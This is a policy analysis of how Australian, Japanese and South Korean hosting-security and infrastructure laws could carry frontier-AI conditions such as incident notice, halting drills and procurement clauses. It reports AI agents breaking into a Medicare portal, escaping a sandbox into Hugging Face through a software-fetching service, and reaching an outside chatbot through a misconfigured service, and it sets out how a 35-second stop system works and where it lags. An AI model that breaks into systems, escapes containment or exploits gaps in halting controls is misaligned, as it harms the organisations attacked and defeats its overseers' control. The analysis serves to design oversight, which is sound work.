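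| Ownership and location | Strong on ownership, with approval for changes; overseas support allowed with controls | Ownership disclosure and review; overseas locations allowed | Strong on location, which the draft would relax; no comparable ownership test |

The regimes check who owns a system and who can access it, but include very little about what it computes. This suits their original purpose, because a system such as a bank's deposit system does the same calculations whoever supplies it, and the danger comes from people who could tamper with it. A frontier AI cluster, however, can cause harm even when a trusted company runs it as planned, because the company may not know what its model will do.

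The Australian Government accepts, in its material on the framework, that data-centre providers do not know what their tenants host. A provider can keep its customers apart and exclude sanctioned ones without knowing whether a tenant is training a model or storing photographs. If the government required NEXTDC to report training runs at Eastern Creek, NEXTDC would have to ask OpenAI for the information and pass it on.

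Australia's system for gathering evidence is more promising than its list of requirements. According to the Hosting Certification Framework's *Application and Readiness Guide*, assessors can use reports from independent security assessors registered under a separate government program, and the framework requires reports on physical security from accredited specialists. An AI condition could use outside experts in the same way, by including a model evaluator's report in the evidence. These experts would need skills that physical security specialists are unlikely to have.

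### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a timeline of these events, based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

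OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its staff knew about it. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that by 24 September the government had told the public that the agent accessed public and non-public files.

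The known damage was small. OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

None of the three regimes would have required OpenAI to give notice. Australia's framework places the duty to disclose on certified providers, and OpenAI was not hosting anything for the government. Even if a certified company hosted the portal, it could only have reported a problem it knew about, and apparently nobody in Australia knew until the email arrived. Running the agent in a hall that OpenAI rented from a certified provider would have made no difference either, because the provider would have seen a tenant using electricity as usual.

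In Japan, designated operators must notify the government of planned equipment and later changes to it. This duty does not cover an attack by another company's software, and an agent that only read files would not clearly meet the Act's test of disruption. South Korea's rules would apply to the cloud hosting a ministry's portal, and good security there might stop such an agent. But if a developer's research model attacked the portal from outside that cloud, the developer would not be the provider under examination, and nothing in the published plans for the new verification would require it to report the attack.

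An incident-reporting condition would have to bind the developer, wherever its machines were. If Australia had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The breach would still have gone unreported for eight weeks because the company hadn't found it. A host that wanted faster notice would also need to require a staffed contact point and monitoring while agents are working. The breach has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

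### A stop within 35 seconds

OpenAI set out its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026, including a central system that can stop research models quickly. According to OpenAI's *Control Room* page, the system connects every research workload in which a model produces output, including the parts of training in which a model attempts tasks. Output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops if the control system fails.

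The infrastructure that runs the models carries out the halt, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program. The 35-second delay occurs because the servers reuse temporarily stored permissions before checking again whether a job may continue, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

A halting condition is therefore technically realistic, at least for a developer that controls its own software, but a fast switch does not guarantee a fast response. 日本時事新聞 also describes a case from 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. If most of that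 time was spent working out what had happened, a 35-second switch would hardly have shortened the delay. A host should therefore limit the time from the first alarm to the halt, as well as the time from the order to stop.

OpenAI's system also leaves the decision with OpenAI. A host would need the legal power to order a halt and someone at the company required to obey at any hour. It could test the arrangement by giving an unannounced order, timing the response, and repeating the drill with the control system switched off. The data-centre provider could confirm roughly when the load on the chips fell, though a drop in power use wouldn't prove that the right job had stopped.

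If the developer refused, the host could order a cloud provider to suspend the developer's account, which might stop every job the developer had there. It could also order the data-centre provider to cut the power, which might stop other customers' jobs too. Neither order would affect a copy of the model in another country.

The existing regimes contain no such test, and regulators would have some reason to distrust the switch because the regimes put great weight on continuity. Australia asks providers about back-up power and disaster planning, and Japan's Act exists to keep essential services running. If a bank's payments depended on the models, an attacker who took over a system that can stop every model within 35 seconds could cause the kind of disruption Japan screens for. A host could reduce this conflict by requiring fast halts for research and training, and a slower, staged shutdown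 for models that support essential services. It would also need to protect the switch as carefully as the model weights.

### Secure hosting as AI safety

Some specialists would object that this comparison undervalues what the regimes already do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a project with more than 50 participants from AI companies, data-centre operators and national security, argues that a safe future depends on strong security and containment of frontier AI development. On this view, a government that keeps spies and saboteurs out of AI data centres has already achieved much of what AI safety requires.

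The other conditions are much less effective if someone steals the model weights, because the thief won't file reports, admit inspectors or obey an order to stop. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists sophisticated insiders, along with hostile states, among the threats to frontier training sites. Australia already requires clearance checks and escorts, which directly address the insider threat.

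Developers also rely on infrastructure security to contain their own models. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then moved risky workloads into stronger sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. It also rearranged its networks so that no single compromised job could open a path to the internet, SecurityWeek reported. The company now trains frontier models without an internet connection. According to 日本時事新聞, it does not yet trust alignment, a model's tendency to behave as its developer intends, to prevent harm by itself during research.

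The July break-in also shows why ordinary hosting security is too narrow. The models got out through an internal service that OpenAI used to fetch software components. The attack began inside the developer's own systems, where its vetted staff had put the models. An assessor could have checked and approved the guards, owners and subcontractors without finding that route.

Containment also matters less once a model is on sale. Customers want models that can browse the web and use their accounts, so the developer has to open some of the connections it closed during training. OpenAI then relies more on the model's behaviour, on filters that block dangerous requests, and on investigations afterwards. Secure hosting still protects the weights, but it doesn't detect whether a paying customer is using the model to plan an attack.

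The value of secure hosting to a host therefore depends on how the developer uses the site. For a training cluster, one of the most useful things to check would be whether models inside it can reach the internet, and by what route. A certification assessor could check much of this from network plans and a supervised test, without seeing the model weights. The existing regimes come close to this check in their coverage of remote access and network separation, but its purpose there is to establish who can get into the system.

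## Adding AI conditions through government purchasing

A government can refuse to buy from a company that won't accept its terms, and it usually needs no new law to do so. Australia's certification and South Korea's verification both depend on this power, which makes purchasing look like the quickest route to AI conditions. (Japan's screening doesn't depend on a sale to the government, although its ISMAP register of cloud services could carry terms in a similar way.)

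The argument for this route has four premises:

1. Companies that run frontier AI compute want government customers.
2. Certification can carry new terms.
3. The terms would apply to the frontier cluster as well as to the part that serves the government.
4. Losing certification would cost a company enough to make it comply.

The premise about the frontier cluster is the hardest to defend.

### What AI companies sell to governments

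Hyperscalers clearly want government business. AWS, Microsoft and Google all obtained certification in both Australia and South Korea, even though the Korean certificate admitted them only to the least sensitive work. Microsoft also has a standing purchasing agreement with the Australian federal government, called a Volume Sourcing Arrangement, which is mentioned in their memorandum of understanding (Australian Government, 2026).

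AI developers started with much smaller contracts. In June 2025, OpenAI won its first Australian federal contract, a one-year deal with the Treasury worth A$50,000. The Commonwealth Grants Commission then signed an A$25,000 contract with the company. Both were below the A$80,000 threshold for competitive tenders, and OpenAI was the only company invited to bid, according to Startup Daily's *OpenAI just won a 2nd Australian government contract*.

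The potential market is much larger. The government plans for every public servant to have secure generative AI on their laptop, according to iTnews' *Gov reveals AI plan as Home Affairs pursues industry briefings*. The Department of Finance runs GovAI, which gives public servants a chat tool and lets agencies connect their own software to approved models. These models come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more* reported.

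OpenAI's pricing in the United States suggests that it wants government customers for more than licence fees. According to OpenAI, it offers federal, state, local and tribal governments free ChatGPT licences, which normally cost $15 per user per month, and halves their usage charges. The offer runs for 27 months from October 2026. The company may hope that officials who get used to ChatGPT will pay for it later, or that government use will reassure other customers.

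Formal agreements between AI companies and the Australian Government are weaker evidence. Anthropic's memorandum mentions exploring ways for the public service to adopt AI, but it gives the company no preference in procurement. The Australian Government's *About the arrangements* describes all such agreements as non-binding and free of financial commitments. The agreements show the companies are interested but don't give the government a contract it could add conditions to.

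### Developers that never sign the Deed

Australia could add an AI clause to its Deed of Certification without going to Parliament, and Home Affairs is already rewriting the Deed. South Korea's NIS could add AI items to the verification rules it plans to publish in the first half of 2027, although it wants the new checks to be shorter and more technical than the old ones.

AI developers are a different matter, because they can sell to agencies without being certified. The Department of Home Affairs' *OFFICIAL Information Use with Generative Artificial Intelligence* lets agencies give staff access to an AI product in any of three cases:

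- A certified provider hosts the product.
- The product comes from OpenAI or Anthropic.
- The product has passed an assessment of foreign ownership, control or influence.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list of certified providers, but Home Affairs cleared them by name, so agencies don't have to assess their ownership. The law firm Mallesons' *Not sensitive?* explains that the clearance covers only OFFICIAL information, the government's routine business, and not more sensitive levels.

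A new clause in the Deed would therefore not bind OpenAI or Anthropic. Home Affairs would also have to change the advisory so that a developer keeps its named clearance only if it signs a similar agreement. This should be easier than amending the Deed, since the advisory is a short policy document and these are the only two uncertified companies it clears by name.

South Korea may have the same gap. The NIS has suggested that generative AI handling only open information could be exempt from verification. A developer selling such a service would then never have to meet an AI condition in the criteria. The government could instead put a condition in the purchasing system 한 described, through which Korean agencies can buy AI and software services as well as cloud computing.

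In the United States, a developer can hold its own authorisation. OpenAI says it took ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets other software use its models, through a faster version of FedRAMP, the American approval program. An Australian equivalent would give Home Affairs a direct agreement with the company that trains the model.

### The enclave objection

Suppose an AI developer runs a 500-megawatt site and the government's work needs 2 megawatts. The developer could put the equipment for that work inside a secure perimeter, have the area certified, and accept every AI condition the government sets for it. The developer could still use the other 498 megawatts to train its next model as before, because the conditions would apply only to the certified area.

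The developer has not broken any rule. Australia certifies enclaves, and South Korea's draft requires separate hardware for public-sector data systems, because separation protects government data from other tenants. But government purchasing terms cover less of a frontier cluster when the host separates government computing more thoroughly.

Providers already operate both certified and uncertified sites. NEXTDC's *Expanding Australia's Sovereign Digital Foundations* (2025) announced that two more data centres, in Adelaide and Darwin, had reached the Strategic level. The company still had four uncertified sites: S6 in Sydney and three small regional facilities. A developer that disliked a new condition could ask for space in an uncertified site like S6, or use a provider with no government customers.

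GovAI's chat service uses only models hosted in Australia and processes data only there, so it brings some AI computing onshore. But this computing is for running finished models, which the developer could have trained abroad.

A recent American case suggests that the problem is real. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to federal agencies under the company's existing FedRAMP authorisation for ChatGPT Enterprise. Only weeks earlier, one of the models had helped carry out an autonomous cyberattack, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). FedRAMP checks how securely a product handles government data, and the attack didn't necessarily make ChatGPT Enterprise less secure. A host that relied on this kind of approval for AI safety would be using a check designed for a different purpose.

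Strict conditions might make oversight worse. A developer that would otherwise have served the government from its main cluster could build a small separate one so that the conditions don't apply to its research. Officials would then know a lot about the government cluster but little about the research, which is more worrying.

### Extending the terms beyond the enclave

Home Affairs could stop certifying enclaves and certify only whole buildings. This would affect most of the certified data centres, whose operators would have to bring their commercial halls up to government standards, move government work to another building, or give up certification. But it would not affect Western Downs, where Anthropic can run its models without any government customers.

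Terms that apply to the whole company are more promising. The Deed already has some, because a change of owner or board must go to Home Affairs even if nothing changes inside the certified enclave. An AI term could work in the same way, but the government would need three things:

- The parent company's signature, or a promise from the local subsidiary to obtain information from it. The subsidiary that sells to the Australian Government may know little about a research cluster in Texas.
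- A definition of the affiliates, sites and AI systems that the term covers.
- A reason connected to the purchase, since trade agreements restrict some procurement conditions.

The last of these is easy to supply for security failures. If a company's agents break into other organisations' computers, any customer that gives the company its data has reason to know about it. It is harder to explain why a department that buys a writing assistant needs a report on every large training run.

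Company-wide terms also work badly for data-centre providers. A term that covered every NEXTDC building would still not bind OpenAI, which is a tenant. NEXTDC would have to put the same duty in OpenAI's lease, and it may not be able to insist, because OpenAI's commitment provides enough demand to make the A$7 billion Eastern Creek project economically feasible, according to Information Age.

A third approach is to attach conditions to the model the government buys. Even when an agency uses a model from a certified enclave, the weights came from a training cluster somewhere else. A condition on the model can require the developer to explain how it trained and tested the model, wherever that happened.

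GovAI is the obvious place to start because the Department of Finance already decides which models it offers and where its chat service can host them. Agencies that want to use an offshore model through GovAI's connection service need a risk assessment and extra controls. Finance could also require developers to let Australia's AI Safety Institute test a model before GovAI offers it. The institute would need enough skilled evaluators to keep up with frequent releases, and Finance would have to decide when an update counts as a new model.

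Some models on GovAI's list would be awkward to cover. Google's Gemma models are open, so an agency or cloud company can run them without a close relationship with Google. The host could pass on Google's published test results, but might not be able to get anything more.

Conditions on a model also don't cover systems that the developer never sells. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal, so testing every product on GovAI would not have revealed it. Purchasing conditions therefore need to include company-wide terms for incidents and security as well as product tests.

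### Government revenue and the cost of a cluster

Government business appears small compared with the cost of frontier compute. The licence figure below illustrates what Australia would pay for 200,000 staff, roughly the size of the federal public service, at OpenAI's standard US government price of $15 per person a month.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract with the Grants Commission | A$25,000 for a year |
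| OpenAI's contract with the Treasury | A$50,000 for a year |
| ChatGPT licences for the whole public service | A little over A$50 million a year |
| AWS's federal government contract, as of 2021 | More than A$283 million in total |
| NEXTDC's Eastern Creek project | A$7 billion |
| Western Downs | Around A$32 billion |

The amounts are not strictly comparable, because some are contracts and others are investment plans, and the AWS figure is old. But spending on licences for the entire public service would take well over a century to equal the cost of Eastern Creek, a gap so wide that better data would be unlikely to change the conclusion.

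Comparing what a company earns from government with what a particular condition would cost it is more useful. If its owners spread the A$7 billion over five years, Eastern Creek costs them about A$27 million a week. A condition that left the site idle for two weeks would therefore cost as much as OpenAI could earn from a year of public-service licences, and a company might reasonably give up the government as a customer to avoid it. It would have little reason to do so if the condition only required it to send an email within 72 hours and keep someone on call.

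Certification may be worth more than the government revenue it brings in directly. NEXTDC advertises its certified sites to government contractors and to customers in defence and critical infrastructure. If it lost its certificates, some of these customers might leave too. But NEXTDC would bear this loss, and the government would still have little influence over a tenant like OpenAI.

A developer that lost its own clearance could also reach agencies in other ways. If Home Affairs removed OpenAI from the advisory, an agency could still assess the company's foreign ownership itself, or use an OpenAI model hosted by a certified cloud provider. An effective suspension would have to cover the model however agencies access it, including through GovAI.

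Depending on one supplier could weaken the government's position over time, as it did with AWS. A department that has built its work around one model will resist losing it. GovAI offers several developers' models through the same service, so agencies can switch more easily. The government will have more influence over AI companies if it keeps that range available, even when one company offers free licences.

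Governments' purchasing power is therefore probably enough to secure conditions that are easy to meet, such as reporting incidents, naming a responsible contact or sharing existing safety documents, but probably not conditions that would delay training or let a foreign government halt it.

### An incident-notice clause

Incident reporting is a good first condition because it is cheap and makes sense across a whole company. A clause in the Deed, and in a matching agreement with OpenAI and Anthropic, might have these terms:

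1. **Duty.** The provider notifies Home Affairs within 72 hours after it, or any affiliate, becomes aware of a serious AI incident anywhere in the world.
2. **Serious AI incident.** An AI system that the company develops or operates breaks into someone else's computer system, gets out of an environment meant to contain it, or disables its own monitoring. Theft of a frontier model's weights also counts.
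3. **First notice.** The company gives the time and nature of the incident, any known effect on Australia, and a contact who can answer questions at any hour. A fuller report follows within 30 days.
4. **Records.** The company keeps a log of incidents and near misses, which an independent assessor can inspect. A senior executive confirms each year that the company has reported everything it should have.
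5. **Breach.** Home Affairs can require a correction plan, suspend new government purchases, or end the agreement in serious or repeated cases.

This clause would have covered the Medicare breach because OpenAI developed and operated the agent, even though it was a research system and not part of any product sold to the government.

The clause would also have sent the notice to Home Affairs, a better destination than the public inbox OpenAI emailed. Services Australia did not confirm the vulnerability until five days after the email arrived, according to Information Age. Home Affairs would need its own staffed contact point and a rule for passing notices to the affected agency the same day.

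If a company must report an incident only once it "becomes aware" of it, a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. The clause should also require reasonable monitoring of agents that can reach the internet, and the reporting period should start when a competent company would have noticed the incident.

Cloud providers need a different version of the clause for their customers' systems. If a customer's agent running on AWS attacked a hospital, AWS would not have developed or operated the agent and might not know about the attack. AWS could agree to report attacks it detects on its servers, but the developer would have to report what its model did. For a data-centre provider, the clause would have little effect unless the tenant's lease also included it.

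Home Affairs could monitor the clause through existing procedures by adding the executive's statement to the annual review and a question about recent incidents to the twice-yearly contract form. It could then compare the answers with news reports, the company's publications and notices to other governments. If OpenAI described a break-in on its website that it had never reported to Australia, officials would have a clear case against it. A company that hid an incident from everyone would be much harder to catch, so the assessor's access to the log is important.

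Penalties need to be proportionate, so the clause would depend on the graduated sanctions that Home Affairs has proposed. Suspending new purchases is probably the most useful penalty, because the company would lose business but agencies would not have to move their existing systems. The Department of Finance would have to apply the suspension to GovAI as well.

In South Korea, the closest place for such a clause is the guarantee that the NIS draft requires from a provider with a control plane abroad. The NIS could define the "cyber security activities" in that guarantee as including prompt notice of AI incidents, but it would have to make the duty continue after the provider passes verification.

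OpenAI has instead offered new internal measures for dealing with rogue agents. White reported in October, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee and described the measures. They may well prevent more harm than a reporting clause would, but OpenAI can change them at any time, and the government would have no contractual remedy.

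Australia may soon have a stronger remedy. The government plans an AI regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that refuse independent checks of their models or don't report cyber security incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the laws planned for 2027 may also bring stricter oversight of data centres.

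If Parliament passes a reporting duty, a company should be able to satisfy both the law and the clause with one notice. Until then, the clause would give officials practice receiving notices and deciding which incidents are serious. The clause couldn't bind a company that trains models at a site like Western Downs but sells nothing to the government, and that gap is the main reason to consider legislation.

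## Adding AI conditions by legal designation

A company can avoid purchasing conditions by not selling to the government, but it would still have to meet duties that a law places on a whole class of facilities or companies.

Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act, Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act all impose duties by class, but each would probably not cover many of the clusters that foreign developers use to train their own models. Japan's law protects essential services, which don't include model training. Australia's law covers data centres that mainly handle certain customers' data. South Korea's law applies to developers, but only for models trained with a very large amount of computing, and most of Anthropic's recent models were trained with less.

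### What Japan would have to change

By July 2025, Japanese ministers had designated 257 operators in 15 sectors, according to *経済安全保障の更なる推進に向けた提言* (2026), the recommendations of the government's expert panel on economic security law. These operators must submit plans for critical equipment before installing it. Suppose NTT Data opens its planned site in Osaka and Anthropic trains models there on its own servers. To screen those servers, Japan would have to change the list of sectors, the definition of a critical facility and the legal test.

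Japan has added a sector before. After a cyberattack on the port of Nagoya in July 2023, the Diet, Japan's parliament, amended the Act in 2024 to include ports.

Choosing the new sector is harder. If the Diet added data centres, the minister could designate NTT Data, and the critical equipment would probably be the systems for power, cooling and building access. Officials would learn who made the cooling plant but not what the tenant was computing. If the Diet added cloud services, the rules would cover companies that rent computing to others, which might not include Anthropic while it trained its own models. To cover the cluster reliably, the sector would have to be defined by use, for example as operating more than a set amount of computing capacity to train or run AI models.

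The panel describes screening as an addition to the laws for each sector, which already impose duties such as providing a stable service. A bank, for example, has a regulator that knows its systems and has supervised it for decades, but Japan would have to choose a ministry for AI clusters and give it staff who understand them.

The Act defines a critical facility by its importance to an essential service. If the Osaka cluster stopped for a month, Anthropic would lose a lot of money, but nobody in Japan would lose electricity or access to cash. The criteria for designating operators also measure how much people depend on a service. For hospitals, the panel recommended considering their size and how easily others could replace them, including in emergencies. The main reason to regulate a training cluster, however, is the harm its models could do. A cluster that runs models for Japanese banks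 and hospitals would fit the existing definition better.

The legal test would need the biggest change, because it covers only disruption caused from outside Japan. The Diet would have to extend the test to the theft of model weights and to harm a model could do to others while the cluster ran normally. It would also have to drop the requirement that the threat come from abroad, because a developer's own model could cause harm from inside Japan.

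Operators don't have to notify the government of equipment they supply themselves. For reasons unrelated to AI, the panel recommended that the Act state clearly that this exemption doesn't apply when another company supplies components such as servers. The change would also stop an AI developer that became a designated operator from avoiding screening by assembling its own cluster from other companies' chips.

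Any new duty would also have to comply with Article 5 of the Act, which limits regulation to what is necessary. A rule for a few very large clusters would be easier to justify as necessary than one for every data centre in the country.

### What the Diet did in 2026

The Diet enacted a major amendment on 10 June 2026, and the government promulgated it a week later as Act No. 38 of 2026, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *経済安全保障推進法等改正法案の審議について* (2026). Much of it does not concern screening. Jiji Press' *Japan to Support Economic Security Biz Projects Abroad* (2026) focused on public investment in companies' overseas projects and on a new government think tank. The changes take effect in stages, the last within 18 months of promulgation according to the Cabinet Office's summary of the bill, which means by December 2027.

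The main change to screening was to add health care. The new rules cover certain hospitals and the public body that will run shared medical records and electronic prescriptions. The health ministry plans to start with at least one hospital in each region and reach at least one in each prefecture after about three years. Newly designated operators will also be able to file plans immediately, instead of waiting out a six-month transition period as before.

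The amendment contains no rules for data centres or cloud providers, although the government had considered them. In slides for a meeting of the panel in December 2025, the Cabinet Secretariat asked whether Japan needed measures to protect both from interference from abroad. The panel agreed in January that the government should consider two types of measure:

- steps to prevent the leak or loss of data held in data centres and clouds, such as controls on supply-chain risk
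- a way to find out, through the operators, where Japan's data centres are and what business they do

It recommended further study because badly designed rules could hold back investment in new data centres. Kimi Onoda, the economic security minister, told the Diet in April that the government would continue to examine the subject.

The second measure would be a good first step for AI as well. A register of each large site's operator, main tenants and computing capacity would show the government which foreign developers had clusters in Japan. Officials would not have to judge any model, and most of the information would already be in the operators' contracts.

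The House of Representatives amended the bill to add a review clause requiring the government to study promptly what measures are needed to prevent economic activity from endangering the country and its people, and then to act on the results. The clause took effect on promulgation. It doesn't mention AI but is broad enough to cover AI clusters.

Committees in both houses mentioned AI in the resolutions they attached to the bill. They named Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's models, as an example of AI that could make cyberattacks more dangerous, and asked the government to check whether the screening system was adequate for this threat. Onoda replied that Japan's cybersecurity office would share information about software vulnerabilities for use in screening, and that ministers could recommend changes to systems already in use. These measures protect the banks and power companies that someone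 might attack with such a model, but the resolutions don't ask for any checks on its developer.

The government plans to amend the Act again in 2027. InfoQuest's summary of a Kyodo report from October 2026 describes a bill that would require several hundred organisations, including banks and hospitals, to notify the government before they give sensitive personal data to others or store it with an outside cloud or data centre. The panel was also expected to discuss rules for cloud and data-centre operators.

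Another October report, セキュリティ対策Lab's *政府、データセンター・クラウドに安全認証制度を創設へ* (2026), describes plans for a security certification for data centres and clouds, amid debate about excluding Chinese and Russian providers. Both plans aim to protect data from hostile foreigners. A hospital that sent patient records to a foreign AI service might have to notify the government, but a developer that trained a model in Osaka on public web pages would not.

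If the Diet passed AI rules in June 2027 and allowed the same 18 months for the last of them to take effect, the duties could start as late as December 2028. NTT Data and Anthropic hope to open part of the Osaka site in 2028. When screening began in 2024, it didn't apply to equipment already in use, so a similar rule could leave the site's first halls unscreened unless the Diet added a duty to register existing clusters.

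### Australia's test of whose data a site handles

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 already covers data centres and clouds, and the Japanese panel cited it as a foreign example, along with American and European rules. Under section 12F, a facility is a critical data storage or processing asset if a provider knowingly uses it "wholly or primarily" to serve, on a commercial basis, government bodies or companies responsible for other critical infrastructure, such as banks and hospitals. For the companies, the service must also involve "business critical data", which includes personal information about at least 20,000 people and information needed to operate the infrastructure.

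If Anthropic uses Western Downs only to train and run its own models, the site will probably fall outside this definition. The law would cover Eastern Creek as a whole only if its main users were government bodies or companies with business critical data. Otherwise, it might cover a separate data hall for government use.

The duties themselves would be useful for AI.

| Duty | What the Act requires | What it would mean for an AI cluster |
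|---|---|---|
| Register | Report who owns, controls and operates the asset, and update the information | The government would know who runs the cluster |
| Risk management program | Reduce cyber, personnel, supply-chain, physical and natural hazards, and report each year | The operator would have to protect the model weights |
| Incident reports | Report a cyber incident within 12 hours if its impact is significant, or within 72 hours for other relevant impacts | The government would hear about break-ins to the cluster, but not attacks by its models |
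| Systems of national significance | On request, prepare response plans, run exercises and test for vulnerabilities | The operator could have to rehearse a response to stolen weights |

Australia's Act counts a loss of confidentiality as an impact on an asset, so the theft of model weights would count even if the cluster kept running. This makes the Act a better basis for protecting weights than Japan's law, which tests for disruption. But both laws protect the facility from outsiders, so if a model escaped from a cluster and damaged someone else's system, the Australian operator would have to report it only if the escape also harmed the cluster.

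Strategic providers are exempt from the risk management program for the assets they use for certified services. If Parliament added AI safety to the program without changing the exemption, the new requirement would not apply to those assets. The government could limit the exemption to the hazards the program already covers, or put matching AI terms in the Deed of Certification.

### Powers to give directions

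Under Part 3 of the Act, the Australian minister can also direct the owner or operator of a critical asset to do something, or to stop doing it, to reduce a security risk. The minister must first have an adverse security assessment from ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, and must have tried to negotiate in good faith. The minister cannot use the power if another regulatory system could deal with the risk. The power suits cases where officials distrust an owner, but it would be hard to use against a trusted developer whose model behaved dangerously, because ASIO assesses threats to security, such as espionage and sabotage, and not the safety of software.

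Part 3A gives the government emergency powers to respond to incidents that seriously threaten Australia's economy, defence or national security. The minister can authorise officials to demand information, or to order a company to take specific action if it is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident itself. For a cyber incident, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security and electronic intelligence agency, can work directly on the company's computers, but only as a last resort and with the agreement of the Prime Minister and the defence minister.

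These emergency powers can extend beyond critical assets to other facilities in the same sectors. Suppose a model running at Western Downs attacked hospital networks across Australia and its developer refused to stop it. If the site counted as part of the data storage or processing sector, the government could order its operator to disconnect the model. Lawyers might dispute whether a company that only runs its own models belongs to that sector. Even if it does, the government could use these powers only when an incident has happened, is happening or is imminent, so it could not use them to demand tests before a training run.

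The Medicare breach would not have met the test, because the known damage was too small.

A minister may be able to bring large AI clusters under the Act without an amendment. The Act lets the minister make rules prescribing further critical assets if the assets belong to a covered sector and are critical to Australia's stability, defence or national security. The case for Western Downs would rest on national security, because a hostile state that stole a powerful model's weights could use the model against Australia. The rules could then apply the Act's register, incident-reporting and risk management requirements to the site. The government would need an amendment before it could require tests of the models or reports of harm to outsiders.

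### Proposals after the Medicare breach

The AI law that the Australian Government plans for 2027 would put duties on developers themselves, including having their models independently checked and reporting cyber incidents promptly. It may also tighten oversight of data centres.

Duties on developers would fill the main gap in the critical infrastructure law, but the government still has to decide which developers to cover. The law should apply to any developer that trains models in Australia, sells to Australians, or has a system that causes a serious incident in Australia. If it covered only companies that train models in Australia, OpenAI could have kept its research agents abroad and never reported the breach. Covering only companies that sell to Australians would leave out a developer that trains a model at Western Downs and sells it elsewhere.

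Local clusters would make such a law easier to enforce. Australia might struggle to collect a penalty from a company whose staff, servers and bank accounts are all in the United States. But a developer with a cluster in Queensland has valuable equipment and a long lease there, and needs the government's goodwill to keep using them.

The independent checks would also need to include internal models, such as the agent that attacked the Medicare portal.

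### South Korea's threshold for each model

South Korea already has a law covering the models themselves, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 imposes safety duties for AI systems trained with computation above a threshold, which a presidential decree sets at 10²⁶ cumulative operations. The duties apply only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

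A company responsible for such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

The Act applies to companies abroad if their activities affect the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign company with no address or place of business in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it passes any of these tests:

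- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $740 million) in the previous year
- revenue of at least 10 billion won from AI services in the previous year
- an average of at least 1 million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year

The representative, who must have a Korean address, gives officials someone to contact and is responsible for submitting the safety results to the ministry. If the representative breaks the rules, the law treats the foreign company as having done so. However, if a rented server hall in Ulsan counted as a place of business, the developer would not need a representative, even if nobody there could answer questions about its models.

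Enforcement is weak so far. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so none can come before late January 2027. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $22,000), and SK's planned investment in Ulsan is more than 200,000 times that amount. If a company neglects its safety duties, the ministry must first investigate and order it to comply, and can fine it only if it disobeys.

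The law may also not cover models that a developer keeps for itself, because it defines an AI developer as a company that develops AI and provides it to others. It puts no safety duties on the company that hosts a training cluster. Its article on AI data centres is mainly about promoting them.

### Most 2026 Claude models fell below the threshold

A computing threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the total before training starts. But it identifies the most capable models only if they are also the ones that took the most computing to train.

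In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave strong evidence against a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. He wrote that Anthropic had used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. South Korea's safety duties would therefore not apply to most of them, however capable they were. Kaplan also said that public estimates of the models' training compute had usually been too high. A regulator that relied on outside estimates could misclassify a model, so it would need the developer's own records and a way to check them.

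South Korea could lower its threshold. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A lower threshold would cover more of the 2026 models, but it would go out of date. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If developers needed only a quarter as much computing each year to reach the same level of ability, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ next year and about 6 × 10²⁴ the year after. The government would have to keep cutting the threshold, and each cut would bring in more companies with fairly ordinary models.

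Kaplan called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer needs it for experiments, producing training data and serving customers, as well as for the final training run. This suggests that a regulator should give more weight to the total computing a company controls than to the amount it used for a particular model.

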